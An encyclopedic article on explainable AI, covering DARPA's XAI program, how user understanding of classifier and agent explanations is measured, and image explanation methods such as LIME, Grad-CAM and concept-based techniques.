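# Explaining deep-learning classifiers and autonomous agents to their users, and whether users understand

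## What is a user-facing explanation, and what would it take to understand one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that produces explanations of what machine-learning systems do and studies how people interpret those explanations. Some explanations are for the engineers who build a system. A user-facing explanation is for a person who has to act on the system's output and who usually did not help build it. It can be a photograph with some regions coloured in, a sentence, a few similar cases, a replay of past behaviour, or a mix of these. The idea goes back to the rule-based programs of the 1970s. A four-year program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave it a major push.

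### Two users and their questions

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), considers two kinds of user. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches more video than she could watch. In an example from *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the software flags a clip and labels it as two trucks performing a loading activity. The analyst has to decide whether to report the clip, spend more time on it or drop it. Such systems raise many false alarms, and their accuracy can drift as the incoming data change. So she wants to know what in the clip produced the label, why the label was not a more innocent one, and which kinds of clip the system mislabels.

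The other is an operator who must decide whether to send a drone on a route. He has to predict how the machine will behave on a mission it may never have flown, in conditions that may differ from those its designers specified, rather than accept or reject a single output. David Gunning, who managed the DARPA program, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that an operator would also want a debrief on why the vehicle succeeded, failed or turned around.

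Gunning and Aha reduce the needs of both to six questions: why the system did that, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

The analyst's software is a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a video clip, to one of a set of labels. The drone is an agent, a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, and the rule by which it picks an action in each situation is its policy. Engineers mostly train classifiers on examples that people have labelled. They often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. In both cases the model is commonly a deep network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers as input, and training sets the weights used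 in the arithmetic.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, use a toy example to show why such a network is hard to read. Take a model that predicts a flat's rent from its area x₁ and its number of bedrooms x₂:

y = 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500

Anyone can see that the rent goes up with the area. Now insert one layer of in-between quantities, which machine-learning researchers call latent features:

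z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232

z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500

y′ = 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125

Multiplying this out gives y′ = −0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂ + 28.6, so in the second model a bigger flat is cheaper. The numbers are only illustrative, but few readers would spot the reversal from the three formulas, even though the formulas specify the model completely. A deep network may have thousands or millions of latent features. It also applies a nonlinear step between layers, so nobody can reduce it to one short formula.

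An explanation interface is the part of a system that shows a user why it produced an output. In Gunning and Aha's sketch, an ordinary network outputs only "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The explainable version adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows a patch of the picture that contains a telling feature. DARPA also asked developers for a dialogue in which users could explore an explanation further, and for designs that took account of the user's task.

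A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why this clip got this label. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for instance that it confuses loading with unloading in poor light. Much of what the analyst wants is local, but her question about which clips fool the system is global, and so is nearly everything the operator wants. People also generalize from local explanations on their own, and somebody who has read thirty will have formed a view of the system, correct or not. DARPA ranked explaining individual decisions as easiest, explaining the whole model's strengths and weaknesses as harder, and helping a user find and correct mistakes as hardest. It expected the last to be beyond most machine learning of the time.

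### Faithful, convincing, understood

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually caused the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose that developers train a second network on justifications written by people, so that it can write a sentence justifying each of a classifier's labels. Its sentences will read like good human justifications, but nothing in the training ties them to what the classifier computed. If the classifier assigned the label "loading" because of gravel in the background, the sentence may well mention trucks and crates. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful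 explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Understanding is also a separate matter. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is from how well the user understands the model's reasoning, and traces some failures of explanation to a lack of that understanding. The rent formulas show that a reader can fail to understand a faithful account, and a printout of a deep network's weights would be far harder to understand. People may also report being satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, as Hoffman and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measures for explainable AI*.

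An explanation can be faithful and understood but not convincing, which is the least expected combination. Druce and colleagues observed this when they paired players of the strategy game StarCraft II with a trained helper agent and explained the agent's failures to them. Some players objected that the explanations "made no sense", and in some cases they rejected correct and consistent explanations that they had understood. They could not think of a reason to fail in that way, because a human never would. The observation comes from user sessions and has no count, so it shows that the combination exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

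"Understood" can also refer to either the explanation or the system, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion. A reader understands the explanation if she can restate and apply it. This can lead her to understand the system if the explanation is faithful. If it is unfaithful, an attentive reader may end up worse off than a careless one, because she has learned something false about the system more thoroughly.

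No single kind of study can settle all of these questions. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on systems that combine images and text, reports that several researchers have argued that participants' ratings capture how persuasive an explanation is, and that faithfulness is hard to assess this way. Participants cannot see inside the network either, so researchers test faithfulness with indirect measures on the model itself, which rest on different assumptions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these measures can vary between tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not show whether the analyst had understood anything.

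The distinction matters more now that many systems produce fluent text about their own work. A language model's reasoning text, the steps it writes before its answer, often looks like a logical derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that this text can omit factors that affected the answer, and that human readers fail to identify which parts of the text caused which other parts.

### Mental models, and whose they are

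Users come away from an explanation with a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that they use to predict what it will do. Hoffman and colleagues include the surrounding task, goals and situation in this model, as well as the machine. The analyst's mental model might be only that the system is reliable on trucks and hopeless with cranes. If true, that would be enough to sort most of her flagged clips. Mental models are rarely complete or even coherent, but they only need to support good predictions in the situations the user will meet.

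Users also bring their own expectations to an explanation. Druce and colleagues recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of StarCraft II experience, who were used to commercial game software that developers tune to behave as players expect. They brought those expectations to a trained network and read human motives into it. One remarked, "It is scared of the big enemies." They gave elaborate accounts of goals, beliefs and tactics for behaviour as simple as attacking the nearest enemy. In many cases these ideas persisted even after warnings about what to expect from the agent. An explanation interface therefore often has to dislodge a wrong mental model before it can supply a better one, and adding information may not be enough to do that.

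Developers and end users need different things from an explanation. In his 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, then a DARPA program manager, says that developers use explanations to see finer details of a system and to modify it. He says that end users need explanations that help them decide and that justify the action they take, while regulators want to know whether patterns of decisions are defensible and meet the rules. A developer who learns that a network responds to a certain texture can change the training data and try again, but the analyst can only decide how far to believe the network's label.

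Users and developers also differ in time and vocabulary. Druce and colleagues expected to have about an hour with each participant and planned to recruit people with no background in AI. They concluded that no explanation could cover a sophisticated agent's behaviour in that time, so they simplified the scenario. They also give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected her in brighter clothing, but the system's inputs are pixels and contain no variable for clothing. A developer can work with pixels, but a user needs them translated into everyday terms, and Druce and colleagues cite evidence that a naive translation produces misleading conclusions. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the value of work on mental models remains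 uncertain without knowledge of users' needs and expertise.

### DARPA's program, 2017 to 2021

Early AI programs applied explicit rules to fairly readable symbols and could print the steps of an inference. Gunning and Aha recall that users needed more than this, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet an explanation. The programs also broke down in messy real conditions. Machine learning handled those conditions better, but nobody had designed its internal representations to be read. According to DARPA, the most accurate methods were often the least explainable. Its well-known graph of this trade-off is labeled "notional" because it illustrates a belief rather than measured data.

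DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. The program had two problem areas, one based on the analyst and the other on the operator: classifying events of interest in multimedia data, and building decision policies for autonomous systems in simulation. Of the eleven teams that built explainable systems, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy, and three on both. Some altered deep networks to learn more explainable features, some used models with a more readable structure, and some treated the network as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its inputs and outputs. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

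The psychology team supplied a diagram of how explaining is supposed to work. A user receives a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation contributes to the user's mental model, the mental model affects how well the user performs the task, and this experience leads to trust, whether appropriate or not. The diagram's main purpose was to show what researchers could measure at each point, from the quality of the explanation to the user's performance. But each link is also an empirical claim, and each can fail. For example, the StarCraft players understood an explanation but would not accept it. Hoffman and colleagues later called the diagram "deficient" as psychology. They hold that explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements, and that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to achieve.

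DARPA's 2016 call asked the psychology team to turn existing theories into a computational model that could predict how effective the other teams' explanations would be, and to check those predictions every year in the program's second phase. The team delivered a large literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). In November 2020, a few months before the program's scheduled end, Mueller presented a version of the computational model to mathematical psychologists in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The model combined theories of how people learn categories from feedback with a formal description of what a learner knows. Mueller offered it as a way to understand what explanation various AI systems need, which is a more modest aim than predicting which explanations would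 work.

The plan for testing also changed. In 2016 DARPA planned to compare all the teams in the second phase on common problems defined by the government evaluator. By 2019 Gunning and Aha described problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator". The change matters for reading the results today, because studies that differ in task, explanation and participants cannot show which kind of explanation works best, however careful each one is.

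Turek puts the total number of participants at 12,700. Of these, 10,800 (about 85 per cent) worked through a study unsupervised, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 had a researcher guiding them.

Turek's first lesson from these studies is that users prefer systems that give explanations with their decisions to systems that give decisions alone. Users could have this preference without understanding the systems any better. He also reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. Letting users give advice to a system, according to Turek, raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did, though this doesn't show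 whether the system deserved that trust.

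## How do researchers test whether a user has understood?

DARPA's plan for measuring explanations, as Gunning and Aha describe it, included users' ratings, tests of their mental models and their task performance. The tests of mental models included predicting what the system would do and how a user should intervene. Gunning and Aha argue that experiments with people are necessary because an explanation's effectiveness lies in how it helps people, though they admit that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient.

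Some measures are easier than others to do well on without understanding. A user can give a high rating without understanding anything. Naming the feature that drives a classifier's decisions requires considerable understanding, but researchers can mark the answer only if they already know the feature.

### Ratings and comprehension questions

The easiest measure to use is a questionnaire. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they provide a short scale to measure it. Users rate how much they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail". Other statements cover whether the explanation seems complete, serves their goals and lets them judge when to trust the system. *Uncertainty Awareness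 and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes a study that used eight items, each with five possible answers. One item was "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works."

The evidence for the satisfaction scale is weak. Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting judged whether each draft item was essential, and the items were consistent with one another. Then eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with so few people, not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly false. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale as widely used but not psychometrically validated. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling, so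 even a perfect version of the scale would measure a feeling.

Comprehension questions are a slightly more demanding test. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a review of user studies, notes that some researchers ask users to recall an explanation or answer questions about it. Good answers show that a user has understood the explanation, but not whether she has understood the system. These questions are most useful for screening participants. Baer and colleagues, for instance, checked before their experiment that people had understood the task, and excluded anyone who failed twice.

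### In the user's own words

Researchers can also ask users to describe how the system works. The user may think aloud during a task, explain the system back to the researcher, draw a diagram, or look for errors the researcher has planted in an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues suggest scoring a description by breaking it into concepts and the relations between them, then counting how many also appear in an expert's account. Their expert explanation of cruise control contains ten concepts, such as the car's speed and the rotation of the drive shaft, joined by seven relations into six propositions. A user who reproduces three of the six propositions has a half-complete mental model by this count.

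This method can reveal misconceptions that a questionnaire would miss because the researcher never thought to ask about them. But transcribing and coding the answers takes a long time. Explaining something also helps people learn it, so asking for a description before another test may change that test's result. Researchers also need a correct description to compare the answers with. An engineer can write one for cruise control, but nobody can write a short description of what a large trained network does. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a classifier whose rule they had chosen. Even then, two people marking 200 short answers initially agreed on only 173, and a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

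### Predicting the output

In forward simulation, the user sees a new input and predicts what the system will do with it. The analyst, for example, would look at new clips and predict how the software would label each one. Her score is the share of clips for which her prediction matches the software's label, whether or not that label is correct.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue for this measure in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People regard a simple linear classifier as interpretable because they can work out its output for any input. By the same reasoning, a user who has learned the right rules from a set of explanations should be able to apply them to new cases.

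People can predict a good classifier's output without knowing anything about the classifier. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies and is right on 80% of the test images. A participant who knows dogs can ignore the explanations, always name the true animal, and predict the classifier's output correctly 80% of the time. If the researchers choose test images so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the same participant scores 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

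With two classes, the score of somebody who simply names the animal he sees is

score = a·h₁ + (1 − a)(1 − h₂)

where a is the share of test images that the classifier gets right, h₁ is the participant's own accuracy on those images, and h₂ is his accuracy on the images that the classifier gets wrong. When a is 0.5 and the two accuracies are equal, the score is 0.5 however well he knows dogs. But people and classifiers may find the same pictures difficult. If he recognises 95% of the animals that the classifier gets right and only 75% of those it gets wrong, he scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 60%, still without knowing anything about the classifier. Balancing the errors removes most of the advantage of prior knowledge, but not necessarily all of it. It also has a price, because participants meet a classifier that looks far less reliable than it is.

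Another solution is to make prior knowledge useless. Colin and colleagues tested lay people on two plant families that few non-botanists could tell apart, and did not balance errors in that test. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied classifiers that grade wine and sort mushrooms from six measured attributes. In their first study, they renamed the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on ideas about poisonous mushrooms.

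### Controls

Researchers testing explanations need a comparison group that gets none. People also learn from the classifier's labels, and without that group researchers might credit this learning to the explanations. In Colin and colleagues' plant task, participants without explanations agreed with the classifier on 70.1% of test images after five training examples and 78.6% after fifteen.

An explanation might also help only by making people look harder at the pictures. To test this, Colin and colleagues gave a third group a placebo, an overlay that marked visually striking regions regardless of the classifier. This group did slightly worse than the no-explanation group on two of three tasks and slightly better on the other, which suggests that closer attention alone helps little.

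The DARPA evaluation was to include a group that received partial explanations, to find out which parts mattered, and a comparison with a separate state-of-the-art system that gave no explanations. Unlike the other comparisons, this last one can show whether a team made its model less accurate to make it explainable.

The test items have to be new, or participants can answer from memory. Giving each participant only one condition also helps. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which the same people always saw the same inputs first without explanations and then with them. Any improvement from practice would then look like a benefit of the explanations.

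Finally, the explanation must not give away the answer. If a caption reads "pointed muzzle, typical of a wolf", a participant can predict "wolf" without learning how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues therefore showed explanations during training and hid them during the test. They let participants look back at the training examples to make the test depend less on memory. Hiding explanations can still make predictions less accurate. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted less accurately when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it. Baer and colleagues kept the explanation on screen but designed it to show only where the important feature was, not which class it indicated.

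Colin and colleagues turn the comparison with the no-explanation group into a utility score:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for a new image x, and P is the probability of agreement over the test images. A participant ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ has studied K images with the classifier's labels and explanations, while a participant ψ⁽⁰⁾ has studied the same K images and labels with zero explanations. If the two groups agree with the classifier on 75% and 60% of test images, Utility-K is 1.25. A score of 1 means the explanations added nothing, and a score below 1 means people did better without them.

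Colin and colleagues measured utility after 5, 10 and 15 training images, with seven new test images each time. They then took the area under the curve of Utility-K against K, so helping people early raises a method's score. The score's maximum depends on the task because utility is the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without them. If the no-explanation group already scores 80%, no method can exceed 1.25, so a difference in utility between two tasks may have little to do with the explanations. In their experiments, some methods helped on two of the three tasks and none helped on the third.

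### Failures, changes and causes

Often the analyst only needs to predict whether the software will get a particular clip wrong. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to imagine when the system would make errors. A researcher can also show users real cases and ask which ones the system will fail on. Overall accuracy is a poor score for this test. If the system is right on 90% of clips, a user who never predicts a failure also scores 90%. Researchers learn more by counting separately how many failures she predicts and how many correct outputs she wrongly suspects. Users may expect any system to fail on a blurred clip, even if they don't understand this one, so the test also needs the no-explanation group.

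In counterfactual simulation, the user has to find a change to the input that would alter the output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had students pick one attribute of a wine or mushroom and move a slider just far enough that they thought the classifier would change its label. The researchers could mark the answers without an expert by running the altered inputs through the classifier. Asking for the smallest change matters because someone who drags an influential attribute to its limit may flip the label without any idea where the boundary lies.

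In the main experiment, which had 340 participants and 27,600 trials, people did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward simulation. The researchers attribute this to the need to reason backwards from the desired output to the size of the change. Counterfactual tasks work well with tables of measurements. Users can't directly adjust the amount of snow in the background of a photograph, so researchers would probably have to prepare altered versions for them to choose from.

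The most direct test is to ask users what the system relies on, such as whether a classifier recognizes a wolf by the animal or by the snow behind it, or which goal an agent is pursuing. A user who answers correctly may know something she could not have learned from accuracy figures. The researchers need to know the answer too, and usually they can be sure of it only if they have built it into the system themselves. Colin and colleagues describe one such experiment, on a synthetic dataset in which the designers controlled the features that biased the classifier. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped participants identify those features better than no explanation. A planted feature is likely to be more clear-cut than one a network picks up by accident, so success with planted features might not carry over to a real system.

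### Can automatic scores replace people?

Human tests can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explanation method on one task at about $50. Still, most developers score explanations by computer, and faithfulness is one of the properties they score most often. A common technique, deletion, removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score for its label drops. Developers treat a steep drop as a sign of faithfulness.

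Colin and colleagues compared these scores with the utility of six saliency methods and found that the scores did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. Baer and colleagues point out that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods' maps also differ in appearance and complexity.

Their own experiment varied how correct the explanations were but kept their look constant. They generated wobbly curves of 200 points and inserted a peak or valley 30 points wide into each. The simulated classifier labelled a curve A if the inserted feature was a peak and B if it was a valley. The wobbles included peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap over the curve to see which part determined the label. To make a heatmap less correct, they slid the highlighted region sideways until it covered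 only 85, 70 or 55% of the inserted feature.

The researchers recruited 200 people with university degrees through Prolific, an online panel, and assigned each to one level of correctness. Participants predicted the labels of 20 curves with feedback, then 20 new curves without feedback. Guessing would score 50%.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean forward-simulation score | Participants who named the rule |
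|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Scores were clearly lower when heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Scores at 70% had little room to fall further, and the data rule out an additional drop of ten points or more at 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Developers would most like to see this comparison settled, because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

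The averages don't show that fully correct heatmaps helped only some participants. With these heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less sharply than their scores. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the other two groups, whose predictions were little better than guesses.

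The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the bad heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. Real saliency maps also have errors other than sideways shifts, and real classifiers rarely follow such a simple rule. Still, these results and those of Colin and colleagues show that a high faithfulness score cannot replace a test with people. Such scores may still be useful for discarding bad explanations before users see them.

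Another possible substitute is a simulated user. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of how people read explanations, with an imperfect memory and a choice of reasoning strategies taken from their interviews. It matched participants' answers better than standard machine-learning models did, and it reproduced their greater difficulty with counterfactual tasks. The researchers propose using it to test early designs, and that limited role seems about right. They calibrated it on human answers about tables with six attributes, and nobody can know whether its errors on a new kind of explanation would match people's without testing that explanation on people too.

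### Is prediction too narrow a test?

Someone might predict a system's output well and still not understand the system. Baer and colleagues' data offer some support for this objection. Of the 23 high scorers who saw fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the classifier's rule, nine gave a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Hoffman and colleagues cite older research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In another study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not the ones who predicted it best.

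Baer and colleagues reply that understanding involves several abilities, of which prediction is the minimum. If an explanation cannot help people predict what a system will do when they have nothing else to go on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. They add that some people who gave the wrong rule may have known the right one but been unable to put an abstract pattern into words.

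The reply is a persuasive defence of using the test, but a score on its own is hard to interpret. A high score doesn't show what the user has learned, and a low score doesn't always mean that the user missed the rule. Nine of the 17 people who named the rule at 85% correctness got fewer than 16 predictions right, perhaps because they knew what to look for but were shown slightly the wrong place. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that users give a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and that researchers use more than one method. They think 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for the slower methods.

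Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* that critics have also faulted studies for using proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for users' real work. Forward simulation is one of these, since guessing labels is not part of anyone's job. It can show whether the analyst has learned how her software behaves, but not whether she will then handle her clips better.

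### How often do researchers test people?

Many papers on explanation methods include no human test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested human testing. The team read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54%) reported some kind of human study. Those 128 papers make up 0.7% of the 18,254.

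The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested an explanation with users. One in five is probably the better estimate for papers of that standard, and even at that rate most explanation methods have not been tested on people.

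Some of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found papers that asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought an output was explainable. Others had participants compare the new explanation with one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

Researchers also rarely measure the same thing in the same way. In the 2024 review of user studies, only 19 of 73 papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample, and even those applied it differently. The review left out image classifiers and agents, so its figures describe systems that work on tables and text. The 73 papers reported 77 studies, of which 46 measured trust in the system and 31 measured understanding of it. Both counts are probably inflated, because "trust" and "understandable" were among the search terms.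 In 33 of the studies, the participants were lay people the system was not designed for. Those studies averaged 165 participants, compared with 24 in studies with expert users.

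## How are an image classifier's decisions explained to users?

An image classifier turns a grid of pixel values into a score for each label it knows, and outputs the label with the highest score. Researchers explain the result in five main ways: they mark the parts of the picture that mattered, name the features that the network detected, show comparable pictures, change the picture until the label changes, or write a sentence explaining the label. These methods answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake one answer for another.

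### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay, usually a heatmap, that marks the parts of an input that most affected the output.

The simplest way to make a heatmap of a classifier's decision is occlusion. The software covers a small square of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the label's score falls. It repeats this across the whole picture and colours each place by the size of the drop. If covering a wolf's muzzle lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 but covering the snow leaves it at 0.9, the heatmap highlights only the muzzle. Because occlusion tests one square at a time, it can miss features that matter. When either of two wheels is enough for the label "truck", covering one of them doesn't change the score, so neither wheel is highlighted.

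*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides several regions of a picture at once. The software divides the picture into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random sets of patches greyed out and collects the classifier's score for each. Then it fits a linear formula to these scores, in which each patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies closer to the original count for more, with a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

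Ribeiro and colleagues limited the formula to ten patches and displayed only those that raised the score, with the rest of the picture in grey. For a photograph of a dog with a guitar, they made a separate display for each of the top three labels: electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador. They also note that if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a summary of Oregon State University's work for DARPA, Li and colleagues (2021) warn that the borders of black or grey areas are themselves conspicuous features to a network, so they replace the hidden parts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture.

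Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), uses the network's internal values and needs no altered copies. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when Grad-CAM appeared, computes many feature maps at each layer. Each is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM takes the maps of the last such layer and weights each by its effect on the label's score:

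αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the label's score, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it. The derivative measures how much the score would change if the value in one cell rose slightly, and αₖ is its average over all cells. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and L is the heatmap.

Take a network with only two feature maps, each two cells by two:

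A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with weight 0.5

A² = [[0, 0], [0, 4]], with weight −0.25

The weighted sum is 2 at top left, −1 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere. After ReLU, the heatmap shows 2 at top left and 0 everywhere else. Suppose that the label is "wolf", the first map responds to a muzzle and the second to a collar. The collar counts against "wolf", but the heatmap highlights the muzzle and leaves the collar blank. The user can't tell whether the collar counted against the label or had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the signs of the weights. In this example, it would show 1 at bottom right, so a designer could choose to display the evidence against the label.

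Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, because the last convolutional layer of a typical network has only seven by seven cells, which the software stretches over the whole photograph. When Li and colleagues examined a classifier of chest X-rays, Grad-CAM highlighted a vague area of the chest, while their own finer map highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image.

A network may have several reasons for choosing a label, even though a single map suggests only one. Li and colleagues searched 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, for regions that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was hidden. In about 80% of the photographs, a region covering no more than a fifth of the picture was enough. About 30% had more than one sufficient region, even though two regions could share at most one of the 49 grid squares each picture was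 divided into. A map of one such region is accurate but incomplete, and the user may wrongly conclude that covering that region would change the label.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map explaining its decisions should change too. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients did change. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced maps that barely changed until the randomisation reached the lower layers. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods produced maps that resembled those from a network trained on the correct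 labels. They noted that an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no classifier, produces similar pictures.

One reason, according to a mathematical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), is that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs parts of the input picture, whatever the network decided. Outlines of objects look like good explanations because the label usually refers to the object. Li and colleagues had relied on a different method that scored well on a test of whether heatmaps land on the object. They later doubted it because objects are usually the most conspicuous part of a photograph, so a map of strong edges will land on them anyway.

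Other researchers dispute how much the randomisation test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds it. If the pictures themselves cause any map to highlight the same place, similar maps do not show that a method ignores the network. Using simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the original conclusions may result from the choice of task. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object that randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Features that were strongly active in those layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should change only in part. They add that the usual similarity measures favour noisy maps, because two noisy maps never look much alike.

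These objections are good reasons against ranking methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, because Nie and colleagues' argument does not depend on the test. Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can vary with the weights and still misrepresent what the network relied on. Users cannot run the test themselves, and the maps that failed it were among the sharpest and most attractive.

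### Concepts

A concept-based explanation describes what mattered to a classifier's decision using features that people can name, such as a wolf's ears, fur or eyes. A heatmap over the wolf's head does not show which of these mattered. To produce a concept-based explanation, researchers have to match something inside the network to a word.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues named single units, each of which produces one feature map, using pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the outlined regions. They measured agreement as the area of overlap divided by the total area that either region covered. They named the unit after its best match if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, so a unit named "wheel" could be active mostly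 on other things.

In a method called TCAV (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018), the user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and supplies some pictures of it and some random pictures. The software feeds both sets to the network, records the activity of one layer and finds the direction that best separates the two sets. This direction is called a concept activation vector. For each photograph of a zebra, the software then works out whether a small step in the "stripes" direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score is a global explanation of the label. It measures how often the step raises the "zebra" score but not by how much, and it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

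Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate the choice of concepts and link them to places in the picture. A language model proposes visual attributes for each label, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill. A second model outlines those attributes in the photographs. The software keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the labelled object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It computes each concept's direction by subtracting the average activity for other concepts' segments from the average for its own. To weigh a concept in a given picture, it blanks out the matching region and measures the relative fall in the label's probability:

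w = (p(with concept) − p(without concept)) / p(with concept)

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. The user sees a heatmap for each concept and a combined one.

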